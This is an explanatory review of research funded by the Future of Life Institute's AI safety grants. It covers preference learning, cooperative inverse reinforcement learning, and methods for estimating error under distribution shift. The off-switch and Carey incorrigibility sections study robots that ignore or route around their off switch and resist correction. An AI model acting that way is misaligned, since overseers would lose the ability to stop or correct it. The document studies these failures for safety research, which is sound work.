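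Open Philanthropy tentatively attributed the shortage of deep learning work to pressure to propose small budgets, which could explain part of it. But everyone faced that pressure, and Russell, Liang and Dietterich did not withdraw. It would explain a shortage of deep learning in particular only if deep learning researchers had better alternatives than other people did.

Many deep learning researchers could not apply because they worked for companies. The call for proposals offered money to researchers "in academic and other non-profit institutions". Ilya Sutskever at Google and the founders of DeepMind had come to San Juan and signed the open letter, but they could not have applied from their jobs. Higher pay in industry probably also left universities with fewer deep learning researchers, and with fewer students and postdocs for them to hire with a grant. This explanation fits the pattern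 well, since industry hiring affected deep learning more than the other kinds of machine learning that won grants.

The wording of the call may also have discouraged some deep learning researchers, but it doesn't explain why neural networks did so much worse than the rest of machine learning. The call's main examples of computer science research were verification, validity, security and control, and it did not name neural networks. Its rule against making AI more capable might have put off deep learning researchers who usually aimed for higher accuracy. But statisticians who wanted better predictions faced the same rule, and nine projects on other learning methods still won grants.

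Personal contacts may have mattered too. Five of the 12 investigators in the strict count are on the San Juan participant list (Christiano, Dietterich, Evans, Parkes and Russell), but none of the three who studied neural networks is. Few deep learning researchers from universities attended, so the people best placed to hear about the program and discuss ideas for it mostly worked on other topics. However, Li found a suitable problem without attending.

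The reviewers' expertise could also have affected the result, but their names are secret, so outsiders can't check how many of them understood deep learning. The eligibility rule is the easiest explanation to confirm. It excluded company researchers, and companies had hired many of the field's leading people.

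## What did the projects on learning human preferences find?

Stuart Russell's and Owain Evans's projects both found that a machine that watches what people do can easily draw the wrong conclusions about what they want. Russell's team concluded that people should sometimes teach the machine instead of acting as they normally would. Evans's team studied people whose mistakes and temptations hide their preferences. Paul Christiano's much smaller grant paid for a less developed idea, and the Future of Life Institute lists no papers from it.

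### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Russell had proposed a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning in San Juan, and he made it the core of his grant application. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it precisely. Russell was one of the paper's four authors, all at Berkeley.

They gave two reasons why ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not solve value alignment. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could end up wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, and harder to fix, the method assumes that the human acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching, but making coffee as fast as possible is a poor way to teach. A good teacher would also show the robot where the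 spare coffee is and what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long.

In a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, a human and a robot share one reward function, R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the state, a is the human's action, b is the robot's action, and θ describes what the human cares about. At the start, θ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. At each step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action and collect the same reward. The game also has a discount factor and a set of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. Since the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, the robot benefits from learning θ and the human benefits from teaching it, even though neither behavior is programmed in.

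Games in which two players have different information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. In this game, θ is the only thing the human knows that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could therefore replace the two players with a single imaginary coordinator, who sees whatever both players see, but not θ. The coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule such as "go left if you want tea and right if you want coffee". The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which one decision-maker doesn't know the full state and acts on probabilities instead. With 100 positions on a map and 10 possible values of θ, it has 100 × 10 = 1,000 hidden states. The robot can act optimally if it knows the current state and its own probabilities for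 θ, without remembering the whole history of the game.

The single-agent problem can still be very large. If the human has 5 possible actions and there are 10 possible values of θ, the coordinator has to choose among 5¹⁰ (nearly 10 million) rules for the human at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided this exponential search in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because the human knows everything relevant, their algorithm can compute what she would do under each θ instead of searching through all the rules. The method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.

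### Why a teacher should not act like an expert

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an example about office supplies to prove their point about teaching. The human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

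If θ is 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, because they are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 and one of each is worth only 1. The robot expects expert behaviour, so it concludes that θ is below 0.5. Because it will learn nothing more, its best policy is to act on the average, 0.25. It makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the human. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

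More generally, if the human makes two staples and the robot makes 90 more, the result is worth 92(1 − θ). If the human makes one of each and the robot makes 50 of each, it is worth 51. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), whereas an expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that always assumes people behave like experts thus gives them a reason not to, and designers should expect experienced users to notice this.

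The team also tested teaching in a simulation. The robot first watched a human steer it around a grid in which some areas gave more reward than others. Then it started from a random square and had to collect reward on its own, using a standard inverse reinforcement learning method to estimate where the reward was. The simulated expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where the maximum was but little else. The simulated teacher chose a path by maximising

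reward of the path − η × (mismatch)²

where the mismatch is the difference between the features of the path and the features that the robot would expect to see, on average, from someone with the human's true preferences. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will sacrifice to be informative. In the paper's illustration, the teacher visited both areas of high reward.

Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, teaching beat expert demonstration on all three measures. The main one was regret, the reward the robot lost because its estimate was wrong. On the other two measures, the advantage was larger when the reward depended on 3 features than when it depended on 10, probably because 3 features are easier to teach. The robot learned most from a teacher when it expected her to be fairly rational but not perfect. It learned nothing from watching her if it expected random behaviour,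 and expecting perfection left it unable to distinguish between the many rewards that predicted the same path.

The teacher in this experiment was an algorithm, not a person, and it knew which learning method the robot used, which most people would not know. The reduction to a single agent relies on an even stronger assumption, that someone can program both the human and the robot to follow a joint plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this clearly infeasible. Their results show how much people could gain by teaching well, but not whether they would teach that way.

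The paper's acknowledgements list several funders, including the Future of Life Institute, DARPA and Russell's new centre at Berkeley. The institute's grant was therefore at most partly responsible for the paper, though it contains exactly the work promised in the grant proposal.

### The off switch

Russell's team next applied the same idea to machines that resist being switched off. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, a Future of Life Institute profile, described a game in which a robot can either announce its plan, giving the human a chance to switch it off, or bypass her and go ahead.

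For example, suppose the robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average. If the robot waits, and the human knows her own preferences, she will stop the plan only when it is bad. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points on average. A robot that was certain the plan was worth 10 points would gain nothing by waiting, and would lose points whenever the human stopped it by mistake.

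The robot's uncertainty gives it a reason to leave its off switch alone, so designers don't have to work out how much to reward it for accepting shutdown. But this works only if the robot's uncertainty is accurate.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

Nearly all inverse reinforcement learning assumed that people are rational apart from random noise, a weakness that Evans's project addressed. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. A program built on the assumption that she chooses what she values may predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she wants.

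They modelled two kinds of systematic error. One was false beliefs, such as going to a restaurant without knowing that it has closed. The other was hyperbolic discounting, a well-known model of temptation. In this model, a person multiplies the value of a reward that is d steps away by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how impatient she is. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $100 today is worth $100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth only $55, so she takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 now and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100. The ordinary discounting used in reinforcement learning never causes such a reversal, because a day's delay always reduces the value by the same proportion.

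People with this bias may or may not know about it. A naive agent assumes that her future self will compare the options as she does now. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts that she will give in to temptation, so she can plan around it.

The paper illustrates the difference with two agents, Alice and Beth, who walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Both prefer a vegetarian cafe to a donut shop, but the shortest path to the cafe passes the donut shop. Suppose the cafe is worth 100 points and is 7 steps away, the donut shop is worth 50 points and is 5 steps away, and k is 1. At the start the cafe is worth 100/8 = 12.5 and the donuts are worth 50/6, or about 8.3, so Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe. After 5 steps she reaches the donut shop. The donuts are now worth the full 50 and the cafe, still 2 steps away, is worth only 100/3, or about 33, so she eats donuts.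 Beth, who is sophisticated, predicts that she would do the same and takes an 8-step detour to avoid the donut shop. By that route the cafe is worth 100/9, or about 11, at the start, which is still more than the 8.3 for the donuts.

A program that assumes Alice is rational can only attribute her path to noise, since anyone who simply wanted donuts would probably have gone to a nearer branch of the same chain. The program that Evans and colleagues wrote uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise is, given her path. If Alice is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist them. With the numbers above, and donuts at 50 points, the cafe must be worth between 67 and 150 points.

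Beth's path is more ambiguous because it also passes a noodle shop. If that shop was closed, she may have gone there for noodles and settled for the cafe. The program gives each explanation a probability, which seems wiser than picking one from a single observation.

### Comparing the program with human judges

Nobody knows the true preferences of an imaginary person, so Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with those of people who saw the same paths.

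In the first experiment, 120 people rated possible explanations. They had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe, and they knew the agent had accurate information. Their favourite explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In the second, 31 people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without knowing about earlier trips or whether the agent's beliefs were accurate. These people preferred explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences to ones based on temptation. The program agreed with them on the three most likely explanations in both cases. So people do explain behaviour by temptation, but mainly when they have some evidence for it.

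The last experiment tested preferences most directly. Fifty people saw an agent choose donuts twice and the cafe once, taking Beth's detour to get to the cafe. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people thought so too. A program without the temptation model inferred that the agent preferred donuts.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The program's 59% is its confidence in one answer, while 54% is the share of people who gave that answer, and the two need not match even if the program reasons exactly as people do. The paper gives a 7-point margin of error for the 54%, and the usual 95% margin for 50 people who each answer once would be about 14 points. With either margin, the judges could have been evenly split. The experiment does support the weaker claim that many people don't simply assume a person prefers whatever she chooses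 most often.

A second paper from the project was about people who plan only a few steps ahead or make rough guesses about the consequences of their actions (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Owain Evans*). It concluded that a program that wrongly assumes these people behave optimally can make arbitrarily bad mistakes about them. The team also wrote an online textbook with free software, partly to attract programmers to AI safety.

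The proposal had also promised tests on real-world data, but the 2015 paper used only small grids. Evans and colleagues named more realistic applications as a priority for later work.

### Christiano's human overseer

Christiano proposed studying a system that does what a human operator would have directed it to do if she had been involved. The machine would not have to work out anyone's values. According to his plan, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), a system is safe but slow and expensive if a person approves every decision, while one that pursues a goal with no oversight is fast but dangerous if the goal is wrong.

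He named two problems with this idea. The system may predict the operator wrongly. If it makes 10,000 decisions a day and 99.9% of its predictions are right, it still makes 10 decisions a day that she would have rejected, and some of those could be serious. The operator may also have no useful opinion, because the decision is too complicated for her to judge without help.

Christiano described possible answers to both in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016). People can spend hours judging just the few decisions the system is least sure about. For example, a phone that has never interrupted a call with a calendar reminder could ask its user whether it should have, but it wouldn't need to ask about the thousandth ordinary reminder. When people can't judge a decision at all, they could use one AI system to help evaluate a slightly more capable one, then use that system to help evaluate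 the next.

The weak point is that errors could build up along the chain. If each system kept 95% of the human preferences captured by the one before, about 60% would remain after ten generations. Christiano had a similar worry. He compared such a machine to a large organisation whose work is too complex for any one member to understand and which ends up pursuing goals its members wouldn't like.

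The only outputs that Kumar listed for the grant were three classes, on AI and values, interactive proofs and cryptography, at a summer program for gifted school students. Filan (2021) said that Christiano finished his PhD in 2017 and then worked on alignment at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. There he helped develop methods that train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. These methods resemble his 2015 proposal, but the resemblance doesn't show that the grant paid for any of the work.

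According to *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), Evans, another of the grant winners, had started a project with Andreas Stuhlmüller by 2018 on "amplification", Christiano's name for having people use AI systems to think through decisions more deeply.

### Can behaviour reveal preferences at all?

Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Sören Mindermann raised a basic objection to all attempts to infer values from behaviour. Their 2017 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, models a person as a reward function and a "planner", which contains all the person's rationality and biases and turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to guess both parts.

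They proved that any reward is consistent with any behaviour, given the right planner. Someone who buys donuts may like them and act rationally, hate them and always do the opposite of what is best for her, or care about nothing and act from habit. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because all three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation. This is worse than the familiar ambiguities of inverse reinforcement learning, some of which researchers can resolve by watching a rational person in enough different environments.

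Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that describes someone's behaviour needs only a few more lines to add that she has no preferences, or that her only goal is to behave exactly as she does. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so a person's true values and their exact opposite are about equally simple. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

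The first part of this argument is a proof that assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann supported with evidence from psychology and the long history of failed attempts to define human rationality. Proving it would probably require an exact definition of a realistic explanation.

They also replied to their own objection, writing that it was "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, and programmers could give a machine similar ones. Armstrong and Mindermann called these "normative assumptions".

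Evans and colleagues had in effect already done this. Their program considered only a few kinds of agent, none of which always did the opposite of what it wanted, so it could never infer that Alice hated everything she ate. The theorem doesn't refute their results, but it means they depend on which biases the programmers listed. If someone has a bias that isn't on the list, the program may treat it as a preference.

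Evans came to a similar view. He told Davey that it was difficult, or even impossible in general, to tell which actions come from values and which from biases. If someone promises to clean the house and then goes to a party, a program can't tell from her behaviour whether she was weak-willed or valued living for the moment. He said one of the project's results was "realizing that this is very difficult, and understanding why it's difficult". This result is modest but useful, because other researchers could otherwise have spent years assuming that more data would solve the problem.

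### When a faulty robot ignores the off switch

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, written with MIRI's support, Ryan Carey (2017) objected that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it considers the right set of possibilities. A robot with a programming error may be uncertain about θ and still ignore the human.

In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ points, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action therefore earns 2 points or loses 50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this error calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54 points, so it takes that action whatever the human tells it. The error therefore leads to a loss of 50 points in 5% of all games. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2 points, the average would be 0.95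 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

Adding an off switch that the robot can choose to obey changes nothing, because the faulty robot expects to gain by carrying on. A switch that the robot has to obey works much better. The human orders the safe action and presses the switch if the robot disobeys, which earns an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 points. But if the robot can find a route that avoids the switch, it will take that route, and the average becomes negative again.

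Carey then tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large fixed reward made even a correct robot shut down needlessly. A reward equal to what the robot expected to get by carrying on worked when avoiding the switch left the robot slightly worse off, but failed when avoiding it brought a small benefit. This second reward is a version of indifference, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists with uncertainty and ignorance as one of three approaches to machines that resist shutdown. An indifferent agent, like those in Laurent Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptible agents, gains nothing by preventing an interruption, while an ignorant one behaves as if an interruption will never happen.

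None of this contradicts the theorems about uncertain robots, which assume that the robot's probabilities are correct. Carey replied that people want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong, which is when that assumption is least safe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* later cited him for the warning that a machine may resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. The 10% error rate is invented, so the example shows what can happen but not how often.

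Carey wanted to keep the approach, and proposed a small shutdown module that could override the rest of the system and was simple enough for engineers to verify. He thought the robot should also have a slight incentive to keep the module, even if its reward function contained errors. He thought it was quite feasible to describe such a system within cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but he did not build one.

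### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often call these problems assistance games, and some have tried to solve larger ones with deep learning. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero plans by simulating what would happen after each possible move, which requires the next state and the reward. For an assistant, both are uncertain, because the next state depends partly on what the human does and the reward depends on θ. *AssistanceZero* therefore learns from many simulated games to predict the human's goal, then plans with those predictions.

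This makes Carey's objection more relevant. He had expected designers to need approximations, because reasoning exactly about every possible goal takes far too much computation. A learned goal predictor is such an approximation, and if it assigns high probability to a wrong goal, the theorem about the off switch no longer applies.

Other recent work studies Evans's problem in people whose choices are improving. Someone who has just moved to a city may eat at several bad restaurants before she finds the ones she likes, and a program that treats her early choices as expert ones will misjudge her taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, studied two kinds of learner. One has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average loss compared with the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. The other gradually comes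 to choose better options more often than worse ones. For each kind, they proved either that a method of inferring preferences has guarantees or that no such guarantee is possible.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) returns to the difference between experts and teachers. Suppose a robot sees someone put the kettle on. If she wants tea, this is the only sensible first step, but if she wants soup, chopping vegetables would be an equally good start. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, and she picks at random between equally good steps, the probability of tea rises to 1 / (1 + ½), or two thirds. That one observation can't raise it further, however rational the robot believes her to be.

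The proposed solution is one round of teaching. A person who wants soup and knows that the robot is watching can start with the vegetables, and a robot that expects this can take a boiling kettle as a clear sign that someone wants tea. The paper gives conditions under which this round is enough to solve the whole game optimally, so the human and the robot don't always need to agree on a joint plan in advance.

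## What did the projects on detecting and preventing machine learning failures find?

Percy Liang's team at Stanford developed a way to estimate a model's error in new conditions without being given the right answers, and a program that answers only when its training data determines the answer. Brian Ziebart's team worked on predictions that become less certain as new data moves away from the training data. These methods have mathematical guarantees, but each guarantee depends on an assumption that may not hold in practice. Most of the experiments also used much simpler models than the deep networks in Fuxin Li's project.

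Thomas Dietterich studied situations that designers had not anticipated. Benjamin Rubinstein studied deliberate attacks on learning systems, and Alex Aiken wanted to rule out mistakes in the code.

### Estimating error without the right answers

A car maker can measure a pedestrian detector's error rate on labelled pictures. When the cars go on sale in another country, the conditions change, so the old error rate may no longer apply, and nobody labels the new pictures to measure it again.

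Suppose each car has three pedestrian detectors, which use a camera, a radar and a heat sensor. A computer can count how often the detectors agree without knowing who was on the road. The camera and the radar agree 74% of the time, the camera and the heat sensor 66%, and the radar and the heat sensor 62%. Suppose also that the detectors' errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another, and symmetric, so each detector is as likely to miss a pedestrian as to report one who isn't there.

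Two detectors agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

agreement = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

This becomes easier to solve with c = 1 − 2e, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses. Multiplying out the brackets gives

2 × agreement − 1 = c₁c₂

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar | 74% | 0.48 | c₁c₂ |
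| Camera and heat sensor | 66% | 0.32 | c₁c₃ |
| Radar and heat sensor | 62% | 0.24 | c₂c₃ |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only the camera's term, c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c₁ = 0.8. Then c₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and c₃ = 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. Since e = (1 − c) / 2, the error rates are 10% for the camera, 20% for the radar and 30% for the heat sensor.

Two detectors would not be enough to determine the error rates. An agreement of 74% fits error rates of 10% and 20%, but it also fits 2% and 25%. If c is 1 minus twice a detector's error rate, the product of the two c values is 0.48 in both cases (0.8 × 0.6 and 0.96 × 0.5). Even with three detectors there is a second solution, in which every c is negative and the error rates are 90%, 80% and 70%. Ruling it out requires knowing that the detectors are right more often than they are wrong.

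### Steinhardt and Liang's general method

The idea of using agreement this way dates from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene. In *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016), Steinhardt and Liang extended it from counting mistakes to measuring how bad they are. One of their main measures was the log loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. If there are two possible answers, a model that puts 99% on the wrong one has a loss of 4.6, compared with only 0.7 for a model that puts 51% on it. Programmers usually train models by reducing this kind of loss, so estimating it can also help improve the model.

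The method needs three "views" of each input, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which play the part of the three sensors. Once the true label y is known, the views must be independent of each other. The loss must also split into a separate term for each view:

L = A(x) − f₁(x₁, y) − f₂(x₂, y) − f₃(x₃, y)

Here f is the score that a view gives to a label, and A doesn't depend on the label. For each view v, let M_v(i, j) be the average score for label i when the true label is j, and let π_j be the share of inputs whose true label is j. If a computer knew these numbers, it could calculate the average loss directly. It can't observe them, because they depend on the true labels. But it can observe the average product of the three views' scores for any labels a, b and c, and independence implies that

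average product = Σ_j π_j M₁(a, j) M₂(b, j) M₃(c, j)

Each choice of a, b and c gives one such equation, and Steinhardt and Liang solved the equations with a standard technique, tensor decomposition. The calculation is similar to the one with the sensors, but the errors don't have to be symmetric and there can be more than two labels.

They proved that the estimate gets within any chosen error ε of the truth, given enough unlabelled examples. Halving ε takes four times as many examples. In practice, doubling the number of labels takes about eight times as many, but the size of the model doesn't affect the number needed. The problem is harder when labels are rare or hard to tell apart using the views. Unlike most methods for distribution shift, this one allows the new data to be completely different from the training data, and allows the right answer for a given input to have changed.

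One ambiguity remains, which corresponds to the second solution for the sensors. If a model has learned to recognise the digits 0 and 1 and people then swap the meanings of the two symbols, unlabelled pictures will look the same as before. The method therefore reports the lowest loss that any renaming of the labels would give, which is the true loss only if the model still has the labels broadly the right way round.

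### Experiments with altered digits

The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To make each test picture, Steinhardt and Liang chose a digit, picked three pictures of it at random and took every third pixel from each, which guaranteed three independent views. They then dimmed the outer parts of the pictures by varying amounts to imitate new conditions.

The researchers trained a model on 10,000 undimmed pictures and accurately estimated its loss on 10,000 dimmed ones without using their labels. They also used unlabelled dimmed pictures to retrain the model. The retrained model did worse than the original when the dimming was slight, but it was far more reliable when the dimming was heavy, and it performed similarly to a model trained on labelled dimmed pictures. Starting with only 300 labelled pictures generally worked too, though the results varied more.

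The pictures were built to satisfy the method's main assumption, so these results show that the method works when that assumption is true. Ordinary pictures of digits don't satisfy it. A thick pen, for example, makes every part of a digit thick, so the parts are related even when you know which digit it is. The paper has a partial solution for labels with several subtypes, such as different ways of writing a 4, but Steinhardt and Liang called the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their approach. They left open whether the method would still work if the views were slightly dependent.

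In the sensor example, suppose that in a fifth of cases a parked van hides a pedestrian and all three detectors are wrong together, and that otherwise their errors are as before. Their true error rates are now 28%, 36% and 44%. The calculation gives estimates of only 9%, 15% and 22%, because the detectors agree more often and the method counts agreement as evidence of accuracy. The camera's true error rate has almost tripled, while its estimated rate has fallen slightly.

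The team did not try the method on deep networks. The paper mentions that the theory would cover a model with a separate neural network for each view, as long as the model adds their outputs at the end. An ordinary image network would not qualify because it mixes information from the whole picture. Using several networks as the views has a similar problem, since networks trained on the same data may well make the same mistakes.

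### Answering only when every consistent model agrees

Liang's team also took a stricter approach, in which a program either answers correctly or returns "don't know". Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, give the example of a user who asks how many painkillers to take, where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

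Their method considers every model that fits the training data, and answers only if all of them give the same answer. They applied it to translating questions into database commands. Suppose a program has seen three phrases with their translations:

| Phrase | Translation |
|---|---|
| cities in Iowa | city, Iowa |
| cities in Ohio | city, Ohio |
| area of Iowa | area, Iowa |

The program has no built-in knowledge of English, so either "cities" or "in" could be the word that means city, and either "area" or "of" could mean area. Four dictionaries therefore fit the data. All four translate "area of Ohio" as "area, Ohio", so the program can safely give that answer, although the phrase isn't in the data. But they give four different translations of "cities of Ohio", one of which is just "Ohio", so the program returns "don't know".

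There may be infinitely many consistent models, so comparing them all one by one would usually be impossible. Khani and colleagues wrote each model as a matrix M that satisfies SM = T, where S records the words in each training phrase and T records the translations. If M can contain any numbers, the safe phrases are exactly those that result from adding and subtracting training phrases. For example, "area of Ohio" is "cities in Ohio" minus "cities in Iowa" plus "area of Iowa". They also proved that comparing two suitably random models is enough, because if those two give the same translation, then with probability 1 all the others do too.

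Allowing any numbers in M adds models that make no linguistic sense, such as one in which a word contributes half a city. Some answers are lost because more models have to agree, but the added models can't cause a wrong answer.

The guarantee holds whatever questions people ask, so distribution shift can make the program answer less often but not less accurately. One version of the method also works when an attacker has changed some of the training translations, provided that the designer knows the maximum number of changes. However, the guarantee requires the true translation rule to be among the models considered. If a word means different things in different phrases and the models don't allow for that, they may all give the same wrong answer.

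The main test used GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, with 600 for training and 280 for testing. The program recovered the right parts of the database command for 70% of the test questions and the complete command for 59%. None of its answers were wrong, even though real English breaks the method's assumptions. The team had used pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words to reduce ambiguity.

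The error-free test is less conclusive than the title's "100% Precision" suggests. The program gave about 165 complete answers, and a program that was wrong 1.8% of the time would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in that many. The best existing system had 91.1% precision and recall, so it answered many more questions correctly but got some wrong. Khani and colleagues warned that the two results were not quite comparable, and suggested using both systems together, with theirs certifying answers where it could. In critical applications, people could handle the remaining questions.

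This method is also untested on deep networks and would be hard to extend to them. A large network has so many adjustable numbers that very different settings can fit the same training data. At least one of those settings would nearly always give a different answer for a new picture, so a program that answered only when they all matched would hardly ever answer. The method works for translation because the team allowed only simple rules.

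The paper acknowledges a grant from the National Science Foundation as well as the institute's award. The institute had asked for research that nobody else would fund, so the paper is not a clear example of that research.

### Ziebart's game against the worst case

Ziebart began his proposal by observing that "I don't know" is often a safe answer but that statistical models rarely produce it. Their predictions tend to be overconfident when new questions differ most from the training data. He proposed considering the worst case that still fits that data.

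Importance weighting, the standard treatment of distribution shift, gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new data. If snow appears in 1% of the training pictures but in 50% of the pictures a car's camera will take, each snowy training picture counts 50 times. This is correct on average, but a single mislabelled picture of snow also counts 50 times. The method can't make up for a complete lack of snowy pictures, because it only reweights existing examples.

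Ziebart's approach treats training as a game between two imaginary players. The first assigns a probability to each possible label of each input and tries to keep the log loss on the new data low. The second, an adversary, chooses the true labels and tries to make the loss high. To keep the adversary from winning easily, its labels must match certain statistics of the training data, such as the average brightness of the pictures that contain pedestrians. Where there is plenty of training data, these statistics leave the adversary little freedom. Elsewhere it can choose almost any labels, so the first player does best by giving them nearly equal probabilities.

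Liu, Fathony and Ziebart (2017), in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift*, give the solution for classification as

P(y | x) = exp(r(x) × s(x, y)) / Z(x), where r(x) = P_src(x) / P_trg(x)

Here s is the model's score for label y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. P_src(x) is how common the input x is in the training data, and P_trg(x) is how common it is in the new data. Without r, this would be the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities.

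The toaster in the earlier example scored 5 for cat and 1 for dog. The table shows how the model's confidence would depend on r.

| r | Meaning | Probability of a cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equally common in both sets of data | 98% |
| 0.1 | Ten times rarer in training | 60% |
| 0.01 | A hundred times rarer in training | 51% |

The model's scores haven't changed, but its confidence has almost disappeared. The formula can also make predictions more confident when r is above 1.

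Ziebart and Anqi Liu published the basic method for classification in 2014, before the grant competition opened. The Future of Life Institute credits the program with a later extension to regression (predicting a number instead of a label) by Xiangli Chen and colleagues, including Ziebart. A regression can give precise but wrong predictions outside the range of its data. For example, a straight line fitted to braking distances at city speeds will give a precise figure for a motorway that is much too short, because braking distance rises with the square of the speed.

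*Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (2016) says that reweighting can "err greatly in practice" when used for this kind of extrapolation. Chen's team instead built regression models that allow for the uncertainty caused by unrepresentative training data, and reported benefits on a number of regression tasks. The institute also lists a 2016 paper by Rizal Fathony and colleagues that applied adversarial reasoning to problems with several labels.

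### What the cautious predictions gain

The preprint of the 2017 paper by Liu and colleagues names no funder, so its experiments are evidence about the method, not about the grant. In one experiment, the team trained models to tell four kinds of vehicles apart, then tested them on data with very different features. Assigning each kind a probability of 25% would give a log loss of 2 bits.

| Method | Log loss (bits) | Accuracy |
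|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 8.15 | 36% |
| Importance weighting | 4.94 | 28% |
| Ziebart's basic method | 1.94 | 36% |

Ziebart's method was no more accurate than ordinary logistic regression, and its predictions were only slightly better than guessing. But it avoided the other methods' confident mistakes. That improves safety if the system can slow down or call for help when it's unsure, but not if it has to act at once and has no safe default.

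In the same paper, Liu and colleagues found a way to give the model many more features. The extra features restrict the adversary more tightly, so the model can make more confident predictions. When the task was to tell handwritten 3s from 8s in test pictures with added noise, the method reduced the loss from 0.48 to 0.39 bits.

The method's main weakness is that it relies on an estimate of r. This is difficult to get for pictures, because small errors can multiply. If a program multiplied separate estimates for each of the 784 pixels in a small picture, and each was 1% too high, the result would be about 2,400 times too high. The team avoided this by training a second model to tell training data from new data and calculating r from its outputs. However, their proofs assume that r is accurate, and they left the effects of errors in high-dimensional data to future work.

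The method also needs a sample of the new data beforehand, or a good idea of what it will look like. A car maker can collect unlabelled pictures in a new country before selling cars there, but it can't collect pictures of a disaster in advance.

The 2017 experiments used kernel methods, which compare each new input with the training examples, rather than deep networks. Anqi Liu, who had helped to develop the regression method, later applied it to control engineering with different colleagues. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (2019) uses the method to estimate forces that a standard physical model leaves out, with a safe landing as the motivating example. Before trying a new flight path, a controller needs an estimate of how wrong its force predictions might be, and the path will usually include conditions that the training data hardly covers. Ziebart's approach suits this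 problem because the controller proposes the path itself, so the new data can be roughly predicted.

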